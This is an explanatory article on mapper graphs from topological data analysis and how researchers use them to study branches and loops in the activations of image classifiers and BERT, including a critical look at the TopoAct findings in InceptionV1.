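# Mapper graphs for interpreting neural network embeddings

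## Hidden representations as clouds of points

A mapper graph is a diagram of nodes and edges that summarises the shape of a large set of points. Each node stands for a group of similar points, and an edge joins two nodes whose groups have points in common. Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Gunnar Carlsson introduced the method in 2007, and biologists and medical researchers have used it to explore large datasets. Since about 2019, researchers have also used it to study the inner workings of neural networks. A network turns every image or sentence into long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A mapper graph of many such lists shows which inputs the network represents similarly, and where groups of inputs merge or divide. Most of the published work concerns the image classifiers InceptionV1 and ResNet-18 and the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which are small or old by the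 standards of 2026.

### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A neural network calculates in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest design, which Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) describe in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, a layer computes φ(Wx + b), where x is the output of the previous layer, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and φ is a fixed function applied to each number separately. Training adjusts W and b until the last layer gives good answers on the training examples.

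Each position in a layer's output list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation for the current input. The whole list is the activation vector. People usually call this vector an embedding when they use it as the model's representation of a word, a sentence or an image.

If a layer has 512 neurons, its activation vector has 512 coordinates and is a point in 512-dimensional space. Ten thousand inputs give ten thousand points, which form a point cloud. Inputs that produce nearly the same activations lie close together. In a network of the simple design above, the later layers receive only this vector, so two inputs that map to exactly the same point must produce the same output.

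### One vector per image patch

Image classifiers are more complicated because most of them are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same neurons to overlapping patches of the image. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced the standard example, InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet. It assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as "snorkel" or "frying pan". One of its neurons may respond to a dog's ear, and another in an earlier layer to a high-contrast vertical line (Carter, 2019).

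A convolutional layer therefore puts out a grid of activation vectors for each image, with one vector per patch. The grid shrinks and the vectors lengthen with depth, as the sizes in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* show:

| Layer of InceptionV1 | Grid of patches | Neurons | Vectors per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a (early) | 28 × 28 | 256 | 784 |
| 4c (middle) | 14 × 14 | 512 | 196 |
| 5b (last before the classifier) | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 49 |

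One could also join the whole grid into a single vector, which for layer 4c would have 100,352 coordinates. Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) note in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* that several methods for comparing layers do this, but they keep the patches separate. So does *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first tool built to explore branches and loops in activations. *TopoAct* used one random patch from each of 300,000 images, giving 300,000 points per layer. Each point represents only part of an image but carries the label of the whole, so a picture labelled with a dog breed may contribute a point that describes only grass.

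### One vector per token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. It is a transformer, a type of network whose layers revise each token's vector using the other tokens in the text. The smaller of its two main versions, BERT-base, has 12 layers, and each layer gives every token a vector of 768 numbers. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore yields 20 points in each layer. Because a token's vector depends on its context, the word "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. Rathore and colleagues ran 81,857 tokens from 4,780 English sentences through BERT-base and obtained 12 clouds of points, one per layer.

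Many tasks need one vector for a whole text. BERT places a token called CLS, short for "classification", at the front of every input, and a classifier uses the last layer's vector for that token as a summary of the text. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned, which matters for anyone who plots these vectors. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) builds on earlier findings that the vectors of other tokens also hold information about the whole sentence.

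Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a particular task. BERT first learns from unlabelled text by predicting masked tokens and whether one sentence follows another. To fine-tune it, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. This changes all of the model's weights, so the model maps the same review to a different point.

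An adversarial perturbation moves the point by changing the input without changing the weights. It is a small change to an image or text, often too slight for a person to notice, chosen to make the model answer wrongly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". It also reported that examples made to fool one network often fool others, even those with a different number of layers or different training data.

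### Why the cloud and not the single neuron

The most direct way to interpret a layer is to find out what each of its neurons responds to, and sometimes this works. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined networks trained on photographs of scenes and found individual neurons that match the concept "tree", although the training data had no labels for trees.

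Many neurons, though, have no such clear meaning and respond to images that have little in common. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet. The 26 letters are enough to write English, but words, the common combinations of letters, reveal far more about what English can express. An activation vector records a combination of neuron activations, and a cloud of these vectors shows which combinations are common.

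Rotating the whole cloud about the origin changes the coordinates of its points, because each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. But it preserves the distances between points, and so the clusters, gaps and loops. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* observed that vector representations are stable only up to a rotation of this kind, and concluded that most of the meaning belongs to the space as a whole. This is compatible with the tree neurons if the conclusion isn't taken to cover every neuron, since a layer can contain a few readable neurons and still spread most of its information over combinations of neurons.

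A cloud contains only the activations that the chosen inputs produce, so a cloud made from holiday photographs will not show how the network responds to X-rays.

### Flat pictures and their distortions

Nobody can see a cloud of points in 512 dimensions, so researchers usually reduce it to two, mostly with one of three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the cloud is most spread out and projects the points onto the first two. The result is easy to interpret but often represents the data poorly. t-SNE is designed only to keep each point near its original neighbours, not to preserve distances in general. Neighbours attract one another and all points repel one another until the layout settles. UMAP works in much the same way, but with stronger attraction, which makes its clusters tighter.

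De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, applied PCA, t-SNE and UMAP to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had converted into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two PCA directions held only 6.6% of the variance, and the resulting plot was blurry. t-SNE and UMAP produced many clusters that matched topics such as mathematics or video games.

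The distance between two clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP picture is not a reliable guide to their distance in the original space, and the gaps can be exaggerated. In pictures of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of in the expected position between two. Continuous structure can also disappear entirely. De Bodt and colleagues also plotted 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue sampled over 120 days of development. Methods designed for gradual change showed the course of development, while UMAP and especially t-SNE broke it into clusters. This failure matters here because a branch in a cloud of activations is also a gradual structure. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) found that t-SNE usually preserved neighbourhoods better than UMAP, but that small changes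 to the data affected both.

Better software will not remove the problem entirely. If a point has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other, a faithful drawing must put all six within some distance r of that point and more than r apart from one another. A flat page has room for only five. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves a general version of this. For almost all possible neighbour graphs on n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, even if some overlap between the two is allowed. Graphs with pronounced clusters typically require the same growth. But most possible graphs look nothing like real data, and some simple shapes, such as chains and rings, fit on a page without trouble. The result rules out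 a general guarantee, but a particular picture may still be good.

It is hard for an interpreter to know which parts of the picture to trust. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* used UMAP to lay out a million activation vectors from InceptionV1 and traced a path across the layout from water to beach to rocky cliffs. It cautions that a path that is smooth in the layout may not be smooth in the original space.

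### Connectedness, branching and loops

Topological data analysis describes a few coarse features of the cloud's shape: whether it is in one piece or several, whether it divides into branches, and whether it closes into loops. Rotating the cloud does not change these features, and one can compute them without flattening it. Ballester and colleagues found that two tools from the field, persistent homology and mapper, have been the most important in the study of neural networks.

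Persistent homology records the scales at which features appear and vanish. It links every pair of points no farther apart than a distance ε, fills in any group of points that are all linked to one another, and tracks the changes as ε grows. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are separate pieces while ε is below 1. At ε = 1 the sides appear, joining the four pieces into one and forming a loop. At ε ≈ 1.41 the diagonals appear, the square fills in, and the loop vanishes. The output, called a barcode, lists the values of ε at which each feature appears (its birth) and vanishes (its death). A loop that lasts over a wide range of ε probably reflects the shape of the data, while one that vanishes almost at once is often noise.

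Barcodes are well suited to measurement. Purvine and colleagues used them to compute distances between the layers of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, in 100 copies trained from different random starting weights. The pattern of distances was similar across copies, with an average correlation of about 0.91. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses barcodes to record the separate pieces and loops in clouds of token vectors.

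A barcode leaves out much that would help with interpretation. It does not usually list the inputs that make up a piece or a loop. It also does not record branching, since a Y-shaped cloud, like a straight line, is in one piece and has no loop. Yet a fork is what one would hope to find where a network begins to separate horses from deer.

Mapper keeps this information. It cuts the cloud into overlapping slices, finds clusters within each slice, and draws a graph in which each cluster is a node and edges connect clusters that share points. A fork in the cloud can then appear as a fork in the graph. Each node keeps a list of its members, so a person can look at the images or sentences in it. The edges show how the nodes are related, so their positions on the page don't matter. *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between persistent homology, which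 gives stable summaries across scales, and mapper, which gives a graph that researchers mostly use for exploration.

Rathore and colleagues argue that mapper preserves more of the neighbourhood structure than t-SNE or UMAP because it forms its clusters in the original space. This advantage is real but limited. De Bodt and colleagues point out that clustering also involves subjective choices, and can arguably distort data even more than a two-dimensional plot does, since it forces continuous variation into separate clusters. They also note that distances between points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly equal, which should be a problem for any method that clusters by distance, including mapper. Mapper partly makes up for splitting continuous variation by using overlapping slices, which let neighbouring clusters stay connected. How well this works depends on how one chooses the slices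 and the clusters.

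## How a mapper graph is built

Besides the data, Mapper needs a lens, which gives each point a number; a cover, which divides the range of those numbers into overlapping intervals; and a clustering algorithm. *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson, 2007) calls the idea "partial clustering" because the algorithm clusters only part of the data at a time.

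### The algorithm step by step

Let X be the point cloud and f the lens. The algorithm also needs a distance between any two points, usually Euclidean distance for activation vectors.

1. Compute f(x) for every point x in X. The set of these values is f(X).
2. Choose a cover V of f(X), that is, overlapping intervals V₁, …, Vₙ that together contain every value.
3. For each interval Vⱼ, collect the points whose values lie in it. This slice is the preimage f⁻¹(Vⱼ) = {x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Vⱼ}.
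4. Cluster each slice separately, using the distances between points in the original space. Number the clusters from all the slices U₁, …, Uₘ.
5. Draw one node for each cluster, and an edge between nodes i and j exactly when Uᵢ ∩ Uⱼ ≠ ∅, meaning that at least one point belongs to both clusters.

Topologists call the result of the last step a nerve. The full nerve of a collection of sets also has a filled triangle for every three sets with a common point, a solid tetrahedron for every four, and so on. The mapper graph keeps only the nodes and edges, which make up the one-dimensional nerve.

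Clusters from the same slice never share a point, so only a point that lies in two slices can create an edge. If the intervals did not overlap, the graph would have no edges. Large overlaps can put a point into more than two slices. For example, Singh and colleagues cover the range from 0 to 2 with intervals of length 1 that overlap by two thirds: [0, 1], [0.33, 1.33], [0.66, 1.66] and [1, 2]. A point with the value 0.9 lies in three of these and can belong to three nodes.

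### Twelve points on a circle

A small example shows how much the graph depends on these choices. Twelve points lie on a circle of radius 1, at the angles 0°, 30°, 60° and so on up to 330°, so neighbouring points are about 0.52 apart. The lens is height, which gives the point at 90° the value 1 and the point at 270° the value −1. Within each slice, any two points closer than 0.6 are linked, and every chain of linked points is a cluster.

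| Interval of heights | Points in the slice | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.3 | 210°, 240°, 270°, 300°, 330° | One (bottom) |
| −0.6 to 0.6 | 150°, 180°, 210° and 330°, 0°, 30° | Two (left and right) |
| 0.3 to 1 | 30°, 60°, 90°, 120°, 150° | One (top) |

The bottom cluster shares the point at 210° with the left cluster and the point at 330° with the right one. The top cluster shares the point at 150° with the left cluster and the point at 30° with the right one. No other two clusters share a point, so the graph is a loop of four nodes. It has the shape of the circle, although no single slice contains a loop.

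Raising the linking distance from 0.6 to 1.8 removes the loop from the graph, even though the data are the same. The points at 30° and 150° are a third of the way round the circle from each other, which puts them 1.73 apart, so they now link and the left and right clusters merge. The graph becomes a path of three nodes.

The choice of lens can also destroy the loop. With the linking distance back at 0.6 and the same intervals, using distance from the centre as the lens instead of height gives every point the value 1, so they all fall into the interval from 0.3 to 1. The twelve points form one chain there, and the graph collapses to a single node.

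### The Reeb graph

Mapper adapts the Reeb graph, an older construction for continuous shapes, to finite data. *Ball mapper* (Dłotko, 2019) defines the Reeb graph using a function f on the shape. Two points x and y are treated as the same if f(x) = f(y) and both lie in the same connected piece of the set of points with that value. Each such piece becomes a single point of the Reeb graph.

If a ring doughnut stands on its edge and the lens is height, a horizontal cut near the bottom meets its surface in one closed curve, a cut through the hole meets it in two, and a cut near the top meets it in one. Shrinking every curve to a point gives a loop with a tail at each end. The doughnut's surface has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube, but shrinking the curves removes the loop around the tube. A graph built with one lens can therefore miss a loop in the original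 shape. Singh and colleagues recovered both loops by using two lenses at once on 1,500 points from such a surface, which they had placed in a 30-dimensional space, but they needed the full nerve, with its triangles and higher-dimensional parts.

The Reeb graph can't be applied usefully to a finite cloud directly, because hardly any two points have exactly the same lens value. Mapper replaces single values with intervals, and connected pieces with clusters. According to Singh and colleagues, a cover that is too coarse yields a simplified image of the Reeb graph, and one that is fine enough recovers it exactly. Their statement concerns continuous shapes, and guarantees for samples of points need further conditions. Finite data also limits how fine the cover can be, since very narrow slices contain too few points to cluster.

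The correspondence between a mapper graph and shape is easiest to see in three dimensions, where the graph can be compared with the original object, which is not possible for a cloud of activation vectors. Singh and colleagues sampled 4,000 points from a computer model of a horse and used each point's average distance from all the others as the lens. The graph had a chain of nodes for the torso, with three branches at one end for the neck and front legs and three at the other for the hind legs and tail.

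### The L2 norm as a lens

The horse's lens is a form of eccentricity. For N points, a distance d and a number q ≥ 1, the eccentricity of x is (Σ d(x, y)^q / N)^(1/q), where the sum runs over all points y. Setting q = 1 gives the average distance. Another common lens is density, which is high where many points lie close together. *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli, 2025) tabulates studies from medicine, biology, finance and other fields, and the most common lens in them is a PCA projection.

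Work on neural networks has mostly settled on the L2 norm, which is the length of the activation vector:

‖x‖₂ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

Here x₁ to x_d are the activations of the layer's d neurons. The vector (3, 4), for example, has norm 5. The norm measures how strongly the layer as a whole responds to an input, whichever neurons produce the response. *Explainable Mapper* uses it for this reason and because it gave meaningful results in earlier studies. Those results are a weak argument for choosing the norm, because few of the studies tried another lens. *TopoAct* also uses the norm, but notes that other lenses are possible and that only rules of thumb exist for choosing one. Some researchers use a network's predictions as the lens instead.

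The L2 norm does have practical advantages. It requires one short calculation per vector, whereas the exact eccentricity of 300,000 points requires about 45 billion distances. The norm and the distances between points also stay the same when the cloud rotates about the origin, so the mapper graph does not depend on the neurons' axes, as it would if the lens were a single neuron's activation.

The weakness of the L2 norm is that it ignores direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same norm, although a different neuron dominates in each. The L2 norm cuts the cloud into shells around the origin. The graph forks where a connected group of vectors in one shell continues as two separate groups in the next, so a fork shows a separation that develops as activations become stronger or weaker. Vectors of equal length that change gradually in direction stay inside one shell, and if there is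 no gap between them, the clustering puts them all into one node. The circle is centred on the origin, so all its points have the same L2 norm, and using that norm as the lens reduced the circle to a single node.

### How many slices, and how wide

The number of intervals n and the overlap p usually define the cover. The overlap is the share of an interval's length that it has in common with the next interval. If the lens values span a range of length R, each interval has length R / (n − (n − 1)p). With n = 70 and p = 30%, an interval covers about 2% of the range. Increasing n gives narrower slices and usually more nodes. Increasing p puts more points in more than one slice, which tends to add edges.

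Intervals of equal length rarely contain equal numbers of points. In InceptionV1, Rathore and colleagues found that the norms in each layer follow a bell-shaped distribution with long tails, so the slices near the middle were crowded. Some of their clusters held thousands of vectors and others only a handful. In a cluster of thousands, the three most common classes may be a poor guide to the rest. The branches and loops that *TopoAct* presents come from relatively small clusters.

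A balanced cover avoids this by making the intervals shorter where the values are dense, so each slice holds about the same number of points. Rathore and colleagues proposed it as an improvement but did not try it. Yan and colleagues used a density-based cover to compare BERT-base with ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type.

### DBSCAN and the elbow rule

Mapper works with any clustering algorithm. Singh and colleagues used single linkage, the chain-linking rule from the circle example, and chose the linking distance with a heuristic they called ad hoc. Studies of neural networks generally use DBSCAN, which does not require the number of clusters in advance and can leave isolated points out of every cluster.

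DBSCAN has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of neighbours, minPts. A point with at least minPts points within distance ε is a core point. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, and so do core points connected by a chain of such steps. A non-core point within ε of a core point joins that core point's cluster. Every remaining point is noise and belongs to no cluster.

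Noise points do not belong to any node, so a mapper graph may leave out part of the data. On the circle, each point has at most two others within 0.6, so DBSCAN with ε = 0.6 and minPts = 5 would classify all twelve points as noise, and the graph would be empty.

To choose ε by the elbow rule, one computes the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is normally equal to minPts, and plots these distances in increasing order. The curve rises slowly over the points in dense regions, then turns sharply upwards at the isolated ones. The height of the curve at this bend, the elbow, is used as ε. Most points then have enough neighbours to be core points, but the isolated ones do not.

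The settings in three studies are fairly similar, apart from ε:

| Study | Network | Intervals | Overlap | minPts | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathore and colleagues | InceptionV1 | 70 | 20%, 30% or 50% | 5 | 1,000 in all layers, or the elbow of each layer (260 to 1,750) |
| Purvine and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 40 | 25% | 5 | Elbow of each cloud (2.5 to 12.4) |
| Yan and colleagues | BERT-base and ModernBERT | 50 | 30% | 5 | Median distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour |

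The values of ε differ so much because activations have no common scale. Even within InceptionV1, the elbow value fell from 1,750 in layer 4a to 260 in layer 5b. Rathore and colleagues also tried a fixed radius of 1,000, which is nearly four times the elbow value for layer 5b. Too large a radius can merge separate clusters, as it did on the circle. Choosing ε separately for each layer is safer, although two layers' graphs then differ in their settings as well as in their data.

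The bend in a real curve is seldom a single point, so the elbow rule rarely gives one exact value. Both studies that used the rule took the elbow from the whole cloud, but DBSCAN runs inside slices, where a point near the boundary loses its neighbours on the other side. The rule also doesn't determine the other settings, and Purvine and colleagues tuned the number of intervals, the overlap and minPts by hand. Methods for choosing the cover automatically exist, but these studies did not rely on them.

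### Ball mapper, which needs no lens

Dłotko started from the idea that the lens, the intervals and the clustering all serve to divide the cloud into overlapping groups. His alternative, ball mapper, does this with a single setting, a radius ε. The algorithm picks a point that no ball covers yet, makes it a landmark, and puts every point within ε of it into a ball. It repeats this until every point is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes have an edge exactly when their balls share a data point.

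On the circle, with ε = 0.6, each ball contains its landmark and the two neighbouring points. If the algorithm goes round the circle from 0°, it makes every second point a landmark (0°, 60°, 120° and so on). Each of the six balls shares one point with the next, so the graph is a loop of six nodes. If the data file instead lists the points at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° first, those four become the landmarks. Their balls cover all twelve points without sharing any, so the graph has four nodes and no edges.

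*Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (Bulauan and Manzanares, 2026) discusses this dependence on the order of the points. Choosing each new landmark as far as possible from the existing ones makes the graph reproducible for a fixed first landmark and tie-breaking rule, but changing the first landmark can still change the graph. *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) recommends computing both kinds of graph for a range of settings and for several orderings of the data.

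Unlike ordinary mapper, ball mapper guarantees that two points in the same ball are never more than 2ε apart. Dłotko points out that a cluster in ordinary mapper can be a long chain whose ends are very different, so two inputs in the same node may not have similar activation vectors. He expects ball mapper graphs to give more accurate information but be harder to interpret, and recommends using the two methods together.

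Ball mapper lacks ordinary mapper's link to the Reeb graph. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) argues that the number of loops in a ball mapper graph mainly reflects how densely the balls cover the data, and that the graph is more suitable as a geometric baseline than as evidence of topology. Yan and colleagues include both methods in their software but concentrate on ordinary mapper because it has stronger theoretical support and has been used more often on embeddings.

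### Reading the drawing

In most drawings, the size of a node shows how many points its cluster contains. The sizes add up to more than the number of data points because a point in two slices is usually counted twice. In the circle example, the four nodes contain 5, 3, 3 and 5 points, for a total of 16, although the cloud has only 12 points.

A node's colour often shows the average lens value of its cluster. If the inputs have labels, each node can instead be drawn as a pie chart with one slice for each class or grammatical role. A node with 30 vectors from pictures of horses and 10 from pictures of deer would be three quarters one colour and one quarter the other. When the lens is the L2 norm, the labels are not used to build the graph, so a branch that contains a single class reflects structure in the activations.

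The thickness of an edge usually represents the Jaccard similarity of the two clusters, which is the number of points they share divided by the number in at least one of them. On the circle, the bottom cluster has five points, the left cluster has three, and they share one, so the similarity is 1/7, or about 0.14. The number of shared points also matters. Every edge of the circle's graph depends on a single point, so removing the point at 30° would open the loop into a path. Bulauan and Manzanares tested how ball mapper graphs change when a fast but approximate search misses some members of a ball, and found that edges with several shared points survived much better. *TopoAct* lets users hide edges with low Jaccard similarity.

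Most tools position the nodes with a force-directed layout, which treats edges as springs and makes nodes repel one another until the drawing settles. This process, not the data, determines the angle of a branch, the length of an edge and the gap between two components. The software by Yan and colleagues also has an anchored layout, which puts each node at the average position of its points in a flat projection such as PCA. This restores some sense of where clusters lie, but it brings back the distortions of the projection, and nodes overlap in crowded areas.

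Several free programs build these graphs, including KeplerMapper, giotto-tda and Gudhi. *Mapper Interactive* (Rathore, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool that recomputes the graph as the user changes the settings, and lets the user select a node, component or path and analyse its points. Its command-line version processed a million points with 256 dimensions in about three minutes. Purvine and colleagues used an extended version of it for their graphs of ResNet-18. At that speed, trying dozens of settings takes little effort. *TopoAct* acknowledges the risk that users will adjust the settings until the graph looks the way they expected.

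## Branches and loops in the activations of image classifiers

Rathore and colleagues used mapper to test whether the branches and loops in InceptionV1's activations match anything a person would recognise. They took 300 photographs from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the dataset the network was trained on, and chose one random patch from each photograph, excluding the edge of the grid. They built six graphs for each of the nine layers from 3a to 5b, 54 in all, by combining three overlaps with two ways of setting ε (fixed or adapted to the layer).

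Clicking on a node shows its three most common classes, up to five photographs from each, and an artificial image that represents the average of the node's activation vectors. Rathore and colleagues name branches, such as "leg" and "face", based on these displays, and often mainly on the artificial images.

### How a vector becomes an image

The technique behind the artificial images is feature visualization, which searches for an image that would produce a given activation vector. Call the node's average vector v. The search starts from an image of random noise, which the network turns into an activation vector h. The program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a score, changes the pixels slightly so that the score rises, and repeats the process many times. The score is

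(h · v) × (cos θ)ⁿ

where h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … is the dot product, θ is the angle between h and v, and n sets how much the angle matters. The dot product alone can be large even when h points well away from v. If v is (3, 4), an image with the vector (6, 0) has a dot product of 18, and an image with the vector (3, 2) has one of 17. The cosines are 0.6 and 0.94, so with n = 1 the scores are 10.8 and 16.0, and the second image wins.

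*Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that this search, on its own, produces noisy, high-frequency patterns. These patterns activate neurons strongly but do not occur in real photographs, and they seem closely related to adversarial examples. One remedy, which Rathore and colleagues use, is to shift, rotate or scale the image slightly at random before each step. Only patterns that still activate the neurons after these changes can then build up.

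Doubling the average vector v doubles the score of every image, so the best image stays the same. The artificial image therefore reflects the direction of v but not its length, even though the L2 norm lens slices the cloud by length. If the image changes from node to node along a branch by more than the random starting noise can explain, the direction of the average must be changing as well as its length.

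A recognisable image is only weak evidence that a node means something. *Feature Visualization* reports that even random directions in activation space often seem interpretable, though less often than the directions of single neurons. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that images made from the centres of clusters, including DBSCAN clusters, seemed less interpretable than images made from the cells of a grid over a two-dimensional projection.

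*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) asked participants which of two new images would strongly activate part of a network. They were right 82% of the time after studying artificial images and 92% after studying real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder task about the causes of activations, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) found 67% accuracy with artificial images and 60% with no reference images.

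*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) used feature visualization to make an artificial image for each output class of InceptionV1, then compared its activations with those of real photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations differed about as much as those of photographs from unrelated classes. The paper recommends feature visualization for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis. The result applies only indirectly to the images in *TopoAct*, which represent averages of nodes in a middle layer rather than output classes, but it is still a good reason to give more weight to the photographs and class names than to the artificial images.

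### Three forks in InceptionV1

The best-known fork is in layer 4c, in the graph with 30% overlap and an adapted ε. Its branching node contains 381 activation vectors, and the three most common classes there are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". Rathore and colleagues explain this odd combination by examining the two branches. The artificial images in the left branch resemble animal legs, and the most common classes are breeds of dogs and horses. The images in the right branch resemble distorted human faces. The photographs from all the top classes there contain people, mostly in close-up, although the class names have no obvious connection with faces. Photographs of rugby players and elephants include both legs and faces, and photographs of wigs include faces, so the branching node would contain features from both branches.

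The missing class names are not a serious objection. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* points out that people appear in many ImageNet photographs, even though very few classes are specifically about people. The random patches are a bigger problem, because the single patch taken from a rugby photograph may show a face, a leg or only the pitch.

In layer 5a, class names provide more of the evidence for what the branches represent. A branching node of 398 vectors includes the bird class "oystercatcher" and the dog class "Brittany spaniel". One branch continues mainly with birds, such as bee eaters, robins and lorikeets, and the other with dogs, wolves and foxes. The artificial images along the first branch resemble bird faces in profile, with changing colours and textures, while those along the second resemble mammals' eyes and snouts. Mapper did not use the ImageNet labels,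 but they divide in the same way as the graph, so the distinction between birds and mammals does not depend on interpreting the artificial images.

The image for the branching node appears to combine a bird's face and a dog's. We can learn little about the network from this, because averaging bird vectors with dog vectors could produce such a blend even if no single vector in the node had features of both.

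The third fork, also in layer 4c, has the weakest support for its name. Its branching node holds 136 vectors, and all the nodes in the fork contain motor vehicles such as minibuses, police vans and fire engines. Rathore and colleagues describe one branch as the dark round shape of a wheel and the other as the pattern of a tyre's tread. Class names can't support this distinction because both branches contain vehicles, so it rests on the artificial images alone.

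### Two loops

In layer 4d, six nodes form a ring. Dog breeds and foxes dominate all of them, and the artificial images for five of the nodes seem to show different parts of the animals: body fur, fur around the nose, ears (in two nodes), and eyes and noses. The sixth node contains a wider range of animals, including Siamese cats and hogs, and its image matches no particular body part. Rathore and colleagues suggest that branches separate different kinds of features, while some loops capture different aspects of the same kind of object.

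With an overlap of 30%, edges join only clusters from neighbouring slices, so any path round such a ring must rise to a higher norm and come down again. In the simplest ring of six nodes, two separate chains of two nodes each connect a node at the lowest norm to a node at the highest. At intermediate norms, the vectors therefore form two groups, which both connect to the same group above and the same group below. This would be a real feature of the cloud, but it has no natural order from one body part to the next, so the lens doesn't support reading the ring as a gradual progression from fur to nose to ear to eye and back to fur.

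A second ring of six nodes, in layer 5a, consists mainly of birds. Three of the nodes seem to show faces in profile. The other three seem to show bodies, legs and feathers, though less clearly. One of these mixes leopards and jaguars with partridges and ruffed grouse. Patterned plumage and spotted fur look alike, so this node may reflect texture more than any part of a bird.

### Do flat projections miss the fork?

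To compare mapper with flat projections, Rathore and colleagues applied t-SNE and UMAP to all 300,000 vectors and highlighted the points from the leg-face fork. In both projections, these points were scattered over the entire picture and showed no fork. This is their main evidence that mapper finds structures the other methods miss.

They started from a structure that mapper had found and looked for it in the projections, but they do not report whether clusters that stand out in t-SNE or UMAP also appear in the mapper graph. The scattering has two possible explanations. The projections may have split up a real structure, which both methods can do, or the points in the fork may not be especially close together compared with other points in the layer, in which case a method that keeps nearest neighbours together would not necessarily group them. Counting how many of each point's nearest neighbours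 in the original 512 dimensions belong to the same branch would help to decide between these explanations.

The flat UMAP layout of the same layer in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* also has animal legs on one side and people on the other. The mapper graph adds the claim that particular groups of leg and face vectors are connected through a common group.

### What the PCA check establishes

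Rathore and colleagues checked the leg-face fork with three PCA plots:

- A plot of the fork's points alone showed the two branches extending in two distinct directions. The wheel-tread fork gave a similar result.
- A plot of all 300,000 vectors from layer 4c showed no branches or clusters.
- For the third plot, they drew the smallest box that contained the fork's points and applied PCA to the roughly 86,000 vectors around them. The fork's points formed clusters that were separable from their neighbours.

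They conclude from the last plot that the fork is not spurious. The plot does make one source of error unlikely, namely the way mapper cuts and reconnects the data, because the fork's points also stand apart in a projection that uses neither slices nor clusters.

But the points were not an independent sample. They were in the fork because DBSCAN had found them packed together within narrow slices, so some separation from the surrounding points was already likely. The neighbourhood was also loose, as 86,000 vectors are 29% of the layer. A stronger test would be to run new photographs through the network and see whether their vectors fall into the same two branches. Applying the same plots to randomly chosen chains of small nodes would show how often an uninteresting structure passes the check.

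The PCA plots support the claim that the points separate, but they don't show what distinguishes the branches. PCA uses only the vectors, so its result would be the same if the "leg" and "face" branches were called "animals" and "people", or "fur" and "skin". These names fit the class lists about as well.

A name can be tested by using it to make a prediction. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* found a feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to both baseball stitching and shark teeth, and used it to predict a misclassification. Adding a small picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark". Ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 photographs, produced the predicted misclassification about 40% of the time. For the leg-face fork, one could collect image patches that people have marked as legs or faces and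 check which branch their vectors join.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used another kind of test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They showed people examples of a feature and asked them either to click where it would be active in a new image or to describe it in words. The features came from six vision transformers, which are newer than InceptionV1 and have a different design. Participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, but their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that model. An interpreter's confidence in a name like "leg" is therefore weak evidence that the name is accurate.

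### Horses, deer and the choice of examples

Rathore and colleagues looked for similar structures in BERT and in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In the last layer of ResNet-18, a node containing both horses and deer splits into a branch for each animal. These names are the dataset's labels, so there is little doubt about what the fork means. The split is also not very surprising, since a layer this close to the output of a network that classifies CIFAR-10 with 93% accuracy has to separate most horses from most deer.

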